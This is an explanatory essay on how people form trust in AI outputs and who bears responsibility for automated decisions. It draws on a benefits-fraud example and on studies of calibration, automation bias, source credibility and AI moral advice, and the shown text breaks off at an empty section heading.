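# Perceived expertise, trust in AI judgements and responsibility for automated decisions

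## What credence, expertise and responsibility mean

Software now helps people decide who gets a loan, which X-rays need a second look and which benefit claims to investigate. Some of it is artificial intelligence in the current sense, meaning it has learned patterns from data, and some follows rules a programmer wrote. Psychologists study when people believe the output of these systems and how closely their confidence matches its accuracy. Philosophers and lawyers study who is responsible when someone acts on the output and causes harm.

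A benefits officer at a public agency opens the file of a man who receives housing support. Overnight, the agency's software compared his record with thousands of others and marked it as probable fraud. The officer does not know how often such flags are right, because nobody has told her and the screen shows only a red marker and a score. She reads the file for a few minutes, finds nothing that confirms or rules out fraud, and signs a letter stopping his payments and ordering him to return the money.

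### Belief, trust and reliance

The officer's credence is how strongly she believes that the man committed fraud, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose it was 0.02 before she saw the flag, roughly the share of fraudulent claims in her office, and 0.9 afterwards. Her stated trust is how far she would say she trusts the software if a researcher asked. Her reliance is acting on its advice, which she did by signing. None of the three determines the others. She could sign with a credence of 0.5 because objecting means an hour of forms, or she could tell a colleague that the software is rubbish and still sign forty letters on its advice.

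Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found this kind of split between trust and use when they interviewed eight graduate students about getting help with electrical engineering. The students trusted human teachers but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used AI despite doubting it. One thought it "terrible at math" but had nothing else to turn to at two in the morning. Eight people are far too few to show how common the split is, but enough to show that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction after reviewing 22 experiments. They describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, and say that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Careful experiments therefore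 measure the quantities separately, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did with changes in confidence, changed answers and reported trust.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a common definition of trust, the willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. This definition fits a benefits office badly, because the claimant, who was never asked whether he trusts the software, is the one who loses his rent money if the software wrongly flags his claim.

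### Seeming expert and being right

Perceived expertise is how competent a source seems, judging by signs such as its label, fluency or confidence. Demonstrated accuracy is how often the source has been right on similar questions whose answers someone later checked. The officer has an impression of the source's expertise but no information about its accuracy.

Even a figure for accuracy could mislead her if it answered the wrong question. Take 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and software that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. The software has classified about 95% of all claims correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that number, yet only 180 of the 670 flags are right, about 27%. An officer who heard "95% accurate" and set her credence at 0.95 would be wrong about most of the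 people she wrote to. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is general: when fraud is rare, a small error rate among honest claimants produces many false flags.)

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's accuracy on the task at hand. In this example, a calibrated officer who knew only about the flag would hold a credence of about 0.27. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives the usual condition from research on industrial automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. An officer who dislikes all computers might happen to hold the right credence, but it would not change if the developers fixed the software, so that officer's trust is not calibrated. For the same reason, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects to the common practice of asking people for one overall trust rating, since calibration depends on how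 trust relates to what the system can do under the conditions in which people use it.

Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when a person accepts incorrect advice and under-reliance when a person rejects correct advice. They count reliance as appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. By this demanding standard, an officer who signed every letter from software that was right 99 times in 100 would get good results but would still be merely complying. One explanation of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise where its reliability ends. The software's flags might be fairly accurate for salaried claimants and nearly useless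 for people with irregular earnings, and the officer would see the same red marker for both.

### The novice's problem

The officer can't ignore signs of expertise and look only at accuracy, and neither can most people most of the time. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) restates the old point that no individual has the time, ability or resources to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's knowledge. To decide whom to depend on, people need something visible to go on. The philosopher Edward Craig held that a good informant must be right and also have a detectable mark of being right, because the inquirer has to pick the informant before knowing the answer. Relying on signs is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes one when the signs no longer indicate accuracy.

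People pick up these signs differently for experts and for instruments. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts patients, who defer to a doctor because of her training and experience, with people using a clock or a calculator, who trust it because of its design and calibration and because it has worked for them before. Like a clock, the fraud software has no professional training, but the officer cannot check its output the way one can check a clock against the true time.

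Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard statement of the difficulty novices face in judging experts. An expert in the objective sense has a substantial body of true beliefs in some domain and the skill to answer new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Goldman asked whether a novice with no useful opinion of her own can be justified in believing one putative expert over another who contradicts him, while remaining a novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two approaches, judging the issue itself and judging the people. Goldman took the second because a novice lacks the training to judge the issue, and he listed five kinds of evidence about the people.

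The officer faces a version of this problem. She has to weigh the software's judgement against the word of a claimant who denies the fraud and knows his own circumstances better than anyone.

#### Arguments

A novice usually cannot check an expert's premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion, but she can watch experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth delivery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. A bare fraud score comes with no argument, while a chatbot supplies as much as the user wants, all of it smooth and usually with no opponent present. Lange (2025) adds in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that warn a listener about a human expert. Some chatbots do now put caveats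 in their answers, but whether answers with caveats are more likely to be wrong is a separate question.

#### Agreement

It seems obvious that two experts count for more than one. Goldman showed that this holds only under a condition. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the claimant committed fraud, $X$ the event that the software flags him, and $Y$ the event that a second reviewer agrees. The weight of both together is a likelihood ratio, which tells how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false:

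$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}$$

If the reviewer is as likely to agree with the flag when it is wrong as when it is right, the last fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence that the flag is right. This is true even if the reviewer agrees only half the time.

In the invented example, the software's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the officer's credence from 0.02 to about 0.27. If an equally accurate second check agreed, and its errors were independent of the software's, her credence would rise to about 0.87. If a colleague countersigns after seeing the red marker and has no other evidence, her credence should stay at about 0.27. Much of the agreement with an AI system may also lack independence, because reviewers often see the output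 first and a second model may have been trained on the same records.

#### Credentials

Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings as a form of agreement, in which established experts vouch for a newcomer. The officer knows that her agency bought the software and told her to use it, so she may reasonably infer that someone tested it. How much that inference supports trusting the software depends on the quality of the test, which she has not seen.

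#### Interests

Novices can often find out who gains from a claim. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The officer can work out that the vendor wants to keep its contract and that the agency wants money back. This gives her reason to be cautious about the claims made for the software, but not to doubt this flag more than any other.

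#### Track record

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can sometimes judge such a record because laypeople can later check some statements that they can't check when they are made. Almost nobody can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the street there that day can see who was right. Someone who keeps being right must know something. Goldman concedes, however, that novices only occasionally have access to such records; a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness did in past trials. The officer has a similar problem, because a flag can be checked only if somebody investigates, and a claimant who gives up and repays looks the same in the files as a fraudster who got caught.

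So the ordinary user of an AI system has plenty of the evidence that Goldman considered weak and a little evidence about interests, but seldom has the track record. The question of responsibility starts with the fact that someone in the agency may well hold the figures the officer needs.

### Who is responsible for the letter

If the man was honest, "Who is responsible?" has several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

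Causal responsibility is the widest kind. A person is a cause of an outcome if their action was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for it. The flag, the officer's signature and the office rule that a flag plus a signature stops payment were together enough to stop the man's payments. The flag and the rule would not have been enough without the signature, so the officer is a cause. By the same test, the manager who wrote the rule, the developers whose code produced the flag, and the flag itself are also causes.

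The forward-looking duty to prevent harm comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. The officer must read the file properly, the agency must find out how often the flags are wrong before it sends letters based on them, and the developers must tell the agency where the software fails. Porter and colleagues add that a duty has to be achievable and must not conflict with the person's other tasks. An instruction to verify each flag in three minutes probably fails to meet these conditions. *What's my role?* (2024) lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities among the ways duties can go missing. In the office described here, nobody seems to have the job of telling officers the error rate.

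Blameworthiness concerns past conduct and requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the person must have been a cause, could have acted otherwise (the control condition), could reasonably have foreseen the result (the knowledge condition), and fell short of a standard of care owed to others. The officer is a hard case because she did not know the error rate but was aware of this, and anyone can foresee how a wrongful letter would harm a man who needs the money for rent. Some blame seems fair if she had time to check and a real way to refuse, and very little if she had neither. It is easier to blame managers who could have asked for the figures but didn't.

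Porter and colleagues call this last notion "moral accountability". Here accountability means something narrower, the duty to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. A person who owes an explanation may have a good one. The officer is accountable to her superiors, and the agency is accountable to the claimant and the public. But the officer's name is on the letter, so the claimant will probably ring her first, and she can tell him only that the software flagged his file.

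Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers. An employer can also be vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs, and *What's my role?* notes that this does not require the employer to have contributed causally. If the employer were a private firm, this would suggest that the firm is liable. A benefits agency is also subject to public law, the rules that govern public bodies, which Porter and colleagues leave out of their framework. If anyone is liable, it is most likely the agency, but the taxonomy alone cannot establish that.

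Software can be responsible in the sense of having a task or causing an outcome. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be responsible in any further sense because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They report that most philosophers and lawyers agree with this conclusion, though not always for that reason. On this view, it is a mistake to speak of "transferring" responsibility to the software, though doing so is sometimes convenient for the people who would otherwise be held responsible.

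### Two questions and a possible link

The case raises two questions that evidence can help to answer. The first is whether trust follows accuracy. If the flags became less accurate, the officer's credence should fall and she should sign fewer letters, and researchers can test whether people in her position behave this way. The second is whether anyone is still answerable for a decision delegated to a system. Some philosophers think delegation can create a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no person can fairly bear it. Others think there are responsible people, but institutions make them hard to find.

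The answers may be connected. If the officer takes the software for an expert, she has a reason not to check its work and, when the letter proves wrong, the excuse that she followed the expert. Everyone else involved could also use their confidence in the software or in other people's work as a reason not to check beforehand and as a defence afterwards. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how designers can say that they built only an early framework, managers that they relied on expert advice, and operators that the system acted by itself. In the benefits office, the manager can add that an officer reviewed every case, while the officer assumes that somebody tested the software.

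This is a hypothesis with little support so far. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may rely on AI because they see a gap in expertise or a chance to shift accountability for errors. Their own interviews did not test that, and partly suggest otherwise, since the students relied heavily on a system they had a low opinion of. If the link is real, people who rate a system as more expert should check it less and feel or receive less blame when it fails. Both effects should shrink once people learn the system's error rate or know that they will have to explain their decisions. If the officer signed because she had forty files to clear by noon, her opinion of the software had little effect on her decision, and she came up with the excuse afterwards.

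## The view that people trust AI for its signs of expertise

One explanation is that people trust AI because it shows the familiar signs of competence. On this view, the benefits officer's jump from 0.02 to 0.9 is an ordinary response to something that looks like expert work. These signs are a useful guide to human expertise because a person usually has to know something to produce them, but an AI system can produce them even when its output is wrong. If this view is right, making a system sound better will raise people's credence even when its accuracy stays the same.

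### The name on the advice

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how the named source of a text affects its readers. They gave students in a Yale history course short articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could carry either of two names. Some students saw the submarine article with the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, at the end, while others read the same text with the name of Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, disguised as a general opinion survey, 93.7% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

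The net share of cases in which students moved towards an article's position, after subtracting those in which they moved away, was 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. The students learned about as many facts either way, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% respectively on a quiz, so they had taken in the distrusted articles and then discounted them. Among students who had not agreed with an article beforehand, 50.0% thought its facts justified its conclusion when they trusted the named source, and 36.7% when they didn't.

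The main result comes from 61 students who each read four articles, and it varied by topic. The gap was 36 points for submarines. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than Fortune magazine, though with about thirty readers for each source, that could easily be chance. The advantage of a trusted source also fades. Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary of the study, shows none left after four weeks. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, also found that trusted sources lost influence over time, at least among readers who were not ready to argue back. This fading is little help to an officer who signs within minutes of seeing the score.

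A reader who can't judge a reactor design is sensible to give an article by Oppenheimer more weight than one in Pravda. His name is evidence of his general reliability, but only if he stands behind the text, and it can't show whether that article is one of his better ones.

An AI may show signs of expertise with no expert behind them. Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese families on choosing universities and degrees until he died in March 2026, and independent developers soon released AI personas based on his books, interviews and speeches. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 115 posts about these personas on the social network Xiaohongshu, and their comments. While Zhang lived, his name stood for his contacts, his current knowledge of the admissions system and his ability to change his mind. The personas keep his name while their developers change the model, the instructions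 and the source material. One commenter who had used a persona thought it repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style.

One seller promised parents an individual consultation with Zhang at home, then added that the service covered installation only. One family did report useful results, but they had bought nearly 600 pages of admissions records, run them through a coding agent, checked the details and left the final choice to the student. Much of the expertise seems to have come from the records and the checking. Shi and DiFranzo studied how people talk about the personas, so their material can't show how much Zhang's name made anyone more likely to believe the advice. It does show that sellers expect the name to attract parents who can't judge the advice themselves.

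### Conversation

ELIZA had no famous name to inspire trust. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* counts it as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for key words in what the user typed, and each key word triggered rules for taking the sentence apart. For example, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, the program could turn "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah" whatever "blah" meant. When no rule applied, it used phrases such as "please go on". Its replies sounded roughly like a psychotherapist's.

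Weizenbaum later said that he wanted a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to describe the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of the fleet. People constantly make this assumption about each other, and they are usually right.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual understanding by computers*, described how a listener's charity towards a conversation partner can reinforce itself. A reply that makes little sense may improve the partner's image, because the listener invents a reason for it and credits the partner with that reason. Once the invented reasons become too many or contradict each other, the whole image can collapse. ELIZA's users believed the program had intelligence that they were supplying themselves. In a passage that *How ELIZA's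 Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* quotes, Weizenbaum warned how easily a program creates "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

The "perhaps" matters because someone can feel understood by a program and still not take its advice on a mortgage. Weizenbaum was reporting what he had seen, and he never carried out his plan to use ELIZA to study how people interpret computers. Later research gives one reason why people readily infer competence from conversation. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an account of work by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar. One would expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, without having tested it. Such guesses are usually right about people, because certain skills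 tend to go together. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way, although a model's skills may go together quite differently. A user who has seen a chatbot write an elegant letter may therefore expect it to get the law in the letter right.

### The reputation of machines

The benefits officer never converses with her software, so none of this explains her trust in it. She sees a marker and a number, which trigger a different habit. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this habit the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective and precise. Oliver Lack and colleagues describe it in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* as a tendency to treat automation as rule-bound, free of human error and better than people at computation.

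This is a good rule of thumb, since calculators do get sums right and do so impartially. But a fraud score is an estimate from past records, even though it looks as exact as a sum. The officer is transferring her confidence in reliable machines to one she knows nothing about. Lack and colleagues describe a similar transfer in medicine, where many studies have claimed that AI outperforms clinicians, but a systematic review found that only a tiny fraction of them had a design that could support the claim.

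People don't credit machines with expertise on every subject. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (2024), participants rated AI as less able to judge a person's morality than their competence. So people treat the fact that a machine produced a judgement as a sign of expertise for some jobs, but may hold it against the machine in others.

When the credential does lead people to trust the system, one result can be automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An officer at the benefits office makes an error of commission by sending a letter to an honest claimant whose file has a red marker. In the invented figures for that office, the software also missed 20 of the 200 fraudulent claims.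 An officer who never opens those files because they have no red marker makes an error of omission.

The distinction comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computerised aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed more of these events than students without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when the gauges contradicted it. The experiment is now old, it tested students rather than pilots, and the aid could not give reasons for its instructions.

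Errors of this kind are weaker evidence of what people believe than they seem, because a student who stops watching the gauges may think the aid infallible or may simply be glad of less work. Errors of commission made despite contrary evidence are stronger evidence, and there are examples in medicine. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians saw AI outputs with explanations, some of which conflicted with established medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, in which laypeople who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Laypeople had little besides the cue to judge the advice by, whereas the physicians could compare it with what they already knew.

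### Fluency, length and confidence

Chatbots also display cues that people associate with expertise in conversation, such as fluency and confidence. Someone who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to say about it, and someone who is unsure usually shows it. Speakers are also expected to assert only what they believe and have evidence for. Listeners can rely on these cues and this norm because most speakers more or less comply, and those who bluff risk getting caught. A language model, however, can write confidently about any subject and can write more without knowing more.

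Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much these cues mislead people. The study later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025). Across the two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read language models' answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

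Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the researchers used these to calculate how probable the model's chosen answer was relative to the alternatives. For the trivia questions, they instead asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then measured how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence each matched the facts.

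One measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts all $N$ estimates into $M$ bins by level of confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of answers in that bin that were correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If people give a group of answers a 0.9 chance of being right on average, and 60% of them are right, the group's error is 0.3, weighted by its share of all estimates. For the GPT-3.5 questions, the error in people's estimates was about 0.29, and people who thought they knew the topic did no better than people who didn't. With all three models, people's estimates had a much larger error than the model's own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how likely the models were to be right.

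The other measure was discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

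The discrimination result is the stronger of the two. The questions were deliberately picked from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant used to a chatbot that gets nine in ten easy questions right would look badly overconfident here, but the same level of trust might be about right in everyday use. Later models also make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. But discrimination doesn't depend on the average level of trust. A person who rates every answer 0.9 scores at chance, however accurate the model is.

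A second experiment presented each explanation in a long version, a short version or a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People had the most confidence in answers with long explanations and the least in bare statements. The extra text didn't improve their judgement, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The participants were mostly not specialists, so the experiment shows that people who can't assess an explanation's content still have more confidence in a longer one. It can't show whether a physicist would gain from a long explanation of a physics problem.

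Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models write this way. The first is that training favours convincing text, because developers often train models on people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones. The second is that a model, after giving an answer, continues with whatever text best fits it, whether or not the answer is right. If the first guess is correct, it is a problem for anyone who relies on such cues, because training would favour the cues themselves.

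#### Wording that expresses uncertainty

In the same experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. To see the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, the researchers set two confidence thresholds, with "not sure" below the lower one and "sure" above the upper one, and kept only the estimates where a participant had happened to see the matching wording. For all three models, in this subset people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

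This result comes from a simulation that discarded some of the data, and no participant used a system whose wording consistently tracked its accuracy. It is still some evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the view. People used the system's wording as a cue, and when the wording tracked accuracy, their confidence in its answers tracked accuracy better too. The problem was the poor match between wording and accuracy, which developers can improve.

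This view also suggests why general warnings achieve so little. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. Shi and DiFranzo mention three experiments on AI-written science texts in which the type of disclaimer had no consistent effect on how credible readers found the texts.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge how far to believe its answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to give their own answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. Participants could not postpone a question or ask someone else. An officer who learns that a flag is doubtful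 can send the file to an investigator before she sends the letter, if her agency lets her.

### Displayed reasoning

Many recent models generate intermediate text, which developers call chain of thought, before they answer. This lets the model do more computation and often improves the answer. Users may see the text itself, a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". Lack and colleagues argue that this display makes a system look like a mind worth deferring to.

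Lack and colleagues' argument has two parts. First, text such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resembles a person thinking, so it invites the user to treat the system as a thinker. This makes the system the kind of thing to which one could hand over a judgement, but it does not produce deference by itself, since one wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose just because they can think. Second, for the user to actually hand over the judgement, the system must also seem to know better than the user does. Lack and colleagues explain this part with the machine heuristic. A chatbot that displays its reasoning seems to combine a computer's precision with a person's understanding.

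Lack and colleagues place the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis at the far end of this process. It holds that the word of an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than oneself, replaces one's own weighing of the evidence rather than adding to it. This can be appropriate with a good doctor, but they think it is inappropriate with displayed reasoning, because the text may not describe the process that produced the answer and the user may still take it as the system's actual reasons. They conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

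Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they say that the evidence about everyday use is largely anecdotal. They cite experiments on related questions. In one, supporting material raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when the material was random. In clinical studies, explanations changed how much weight doctors gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad, and in some cases specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found is also consistent with the argument. None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI's resemblance to a thinking person, which is what the argument is about. Lack and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but someone who doesn't click may trust the summary or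 may not care much about the answer.

A direct test would show three groups the same answers, some right and some wrong. One group would see human-sounding reasoning, another the same steps in impersonal notation, and the third no reasoning. If Lack and colleagues are right, the human-sounding version should make people more likely to describe the system as thinking, and should increase acceptance of wrong answers mainly among people who already rate the system above themselves. If the impersonal version had the same effects, the resemblance to a mind would explain little of them, and the extra text alone might be enough to produce them.

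One objection to the recommendation is that if models that generate intermediate steps tend to answer better, users have a good reason to prefer them. Like Oppenheimer's name, the steps are evidence about the source in general, and a user goes wrong only when she treats them as evidence that a particular answer is right. Readers who know the subject may also find the faulty step, so hiding the reasoning would remove one way for them to catch mistakes. However, Lack and colleagues doubt that even faithful explanations lead people to reject wrong outputs.

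### Moral advice

Researchers can compare how strongly people believe an answer about physics or trivia with whether it is correct. Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so studies of moral advice have often measured only perceived expertise.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by undergraduates and GPT-4 without telling them who had written each one. Participants found GPT-4's answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. When they then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it correctly about 80% of the time, so something in the text revealed its source. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*,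 a reply to the study, attributes the higher ratings to style.

A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

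The ratings don't support that conclusion. They show that readers found the advice good, which is useful for predicting whether people will take it. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that online raters who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length, and that their average opinion is no more reliable than his. Replying that Appiah has no special claim to be right either would remove the standard by which GPT-4o might have surpassed him.

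Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, raise the problem that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with the columns in the test. Their own pilot study used 20 dilemmas published after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4, and they gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that its style would resemble his. The raters included laypeople, MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Ratings of usefulness did not differ detectably between GPT-4 and Appiah. When raters had to choose, laypeople picked GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the ethics panel 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%, and only the laypeople's preference was clearly above chance. The study had too few experts to establish whether they differ from laypeople. Its findings still make it harder to attribute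 the whole result to naive readers or to a chatbot's usual style, although GPT-4 may have benefited from imitating Appiah's.

Adding more experts would make the panel better informed but would not establish which answers are correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that medical ethicists disagree about cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. It discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one ethicist's verdicts and could not learn from two who disagreed. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists, which is itself disputed.

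People can check whether an AI's answers are consistent without knowing which answer is right. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and spares several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a verdict in the rest. At those rates, two people asking the question separately would get opposite answers about one time in four. GPT-4o was more consistent on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, advising against it 89.0% of the time and never in favour.

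Another check is whether an AI's advice changes when the question is reworded. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do, and also showed a bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice can seem compelling without being sound. An adviser that passes such tests may still be wrong, since bad advice can be consistent. But a rater who sees only one polished answer to one dilemma cannot tell whether the next user got the opposite answer.

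## The view that deferring to AI is often reasonable

Doubting a good source is a mistake too. If a program answers some kind of question correctly more often than its user does, the user will usually do better by following it, even without knowing how it works. This was true of simple statistical formulas long before chatbots existed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, and did better far more often than they did worse.

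How much weight advice deserves depends on how often the adviser is right, so telling everyone to trust AI less would make the users of good systems worse off. Someone who holds this view can still accept that fluent text leads people to trust bad systems.

### How far advice should move a belief

Suppose a person must choose between two answers, A and B, and exactly one is right. She gives A a credence of 0.6 and B a credence of 0.4. An adviser, which might be a colleague or a program, then says B. Let $r$ be the share of such questions that the adviser gets right, whichever answer is true, and assume that its mistakes are independent of hers. Her new credence in B should be:

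$$P(B \mid \text{adviser says } B) = \frac{0.4\,r}{0.4\,r + 0.6\,(1-r)}$$

If the adviser is right 90% of the time, her credence in B should rise from 0.4 to about 0.86 (0.36 / 0.42). If it is right 60% of the time, her credence should rise to 0.5, because the adviser is as reliable as she is and the two opinions cancel out. If it is right 50% of the time, she has learned nothing and her credence should stay at 0.4.

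Over 100 questions like this one, she would get 60 right on her own and 90 right by following the adviser that is 90% accurate. Their answers would differ on 42 of the questions, and the adviser would be right on 36 of those.

Now suppose she believes an adviser is 90% accurate when it is only 60% accurate. She will give B a credence of 0.86 when the evidence supports 0.5. Switching to B doesn't make her answer worse, since A and B are equally likely, but she may skip a check that she would have made at 0.5. If the adviser were only 55% accurate, B would deserve a credence of 0.45, so she would also be switching to the less likely answer. If she instead believes a 90% accurate adviser is only 60% accurate, she will be undecided between A and B even though B is six times as likely.

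The adviser and the user may also share mistakes, for example because she learned the subject from the same web pages that a developer used to train the model. Suppose her accuracy is still 60% and the adviser's 90%, but both are wrong on 8 questions in 100, instead of the 4 that independence would produce. When the adviser agrees with her, A deserves a credence of 0.88 instead of 0.93. When it contradicts her, B deserves 0.94 instead of 0.86, because fewer of the adviser's mistakes fall on questions that she gets right. So if the adviser's overall accuracy stays the same, shared mistakes make its agreement less reassuring and its disagreement a better reason for her to change her mind. The danger is that nothing prompts her to check the 8 questions on which both give the same wrong answer.

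### Distrust after seeing a mistake

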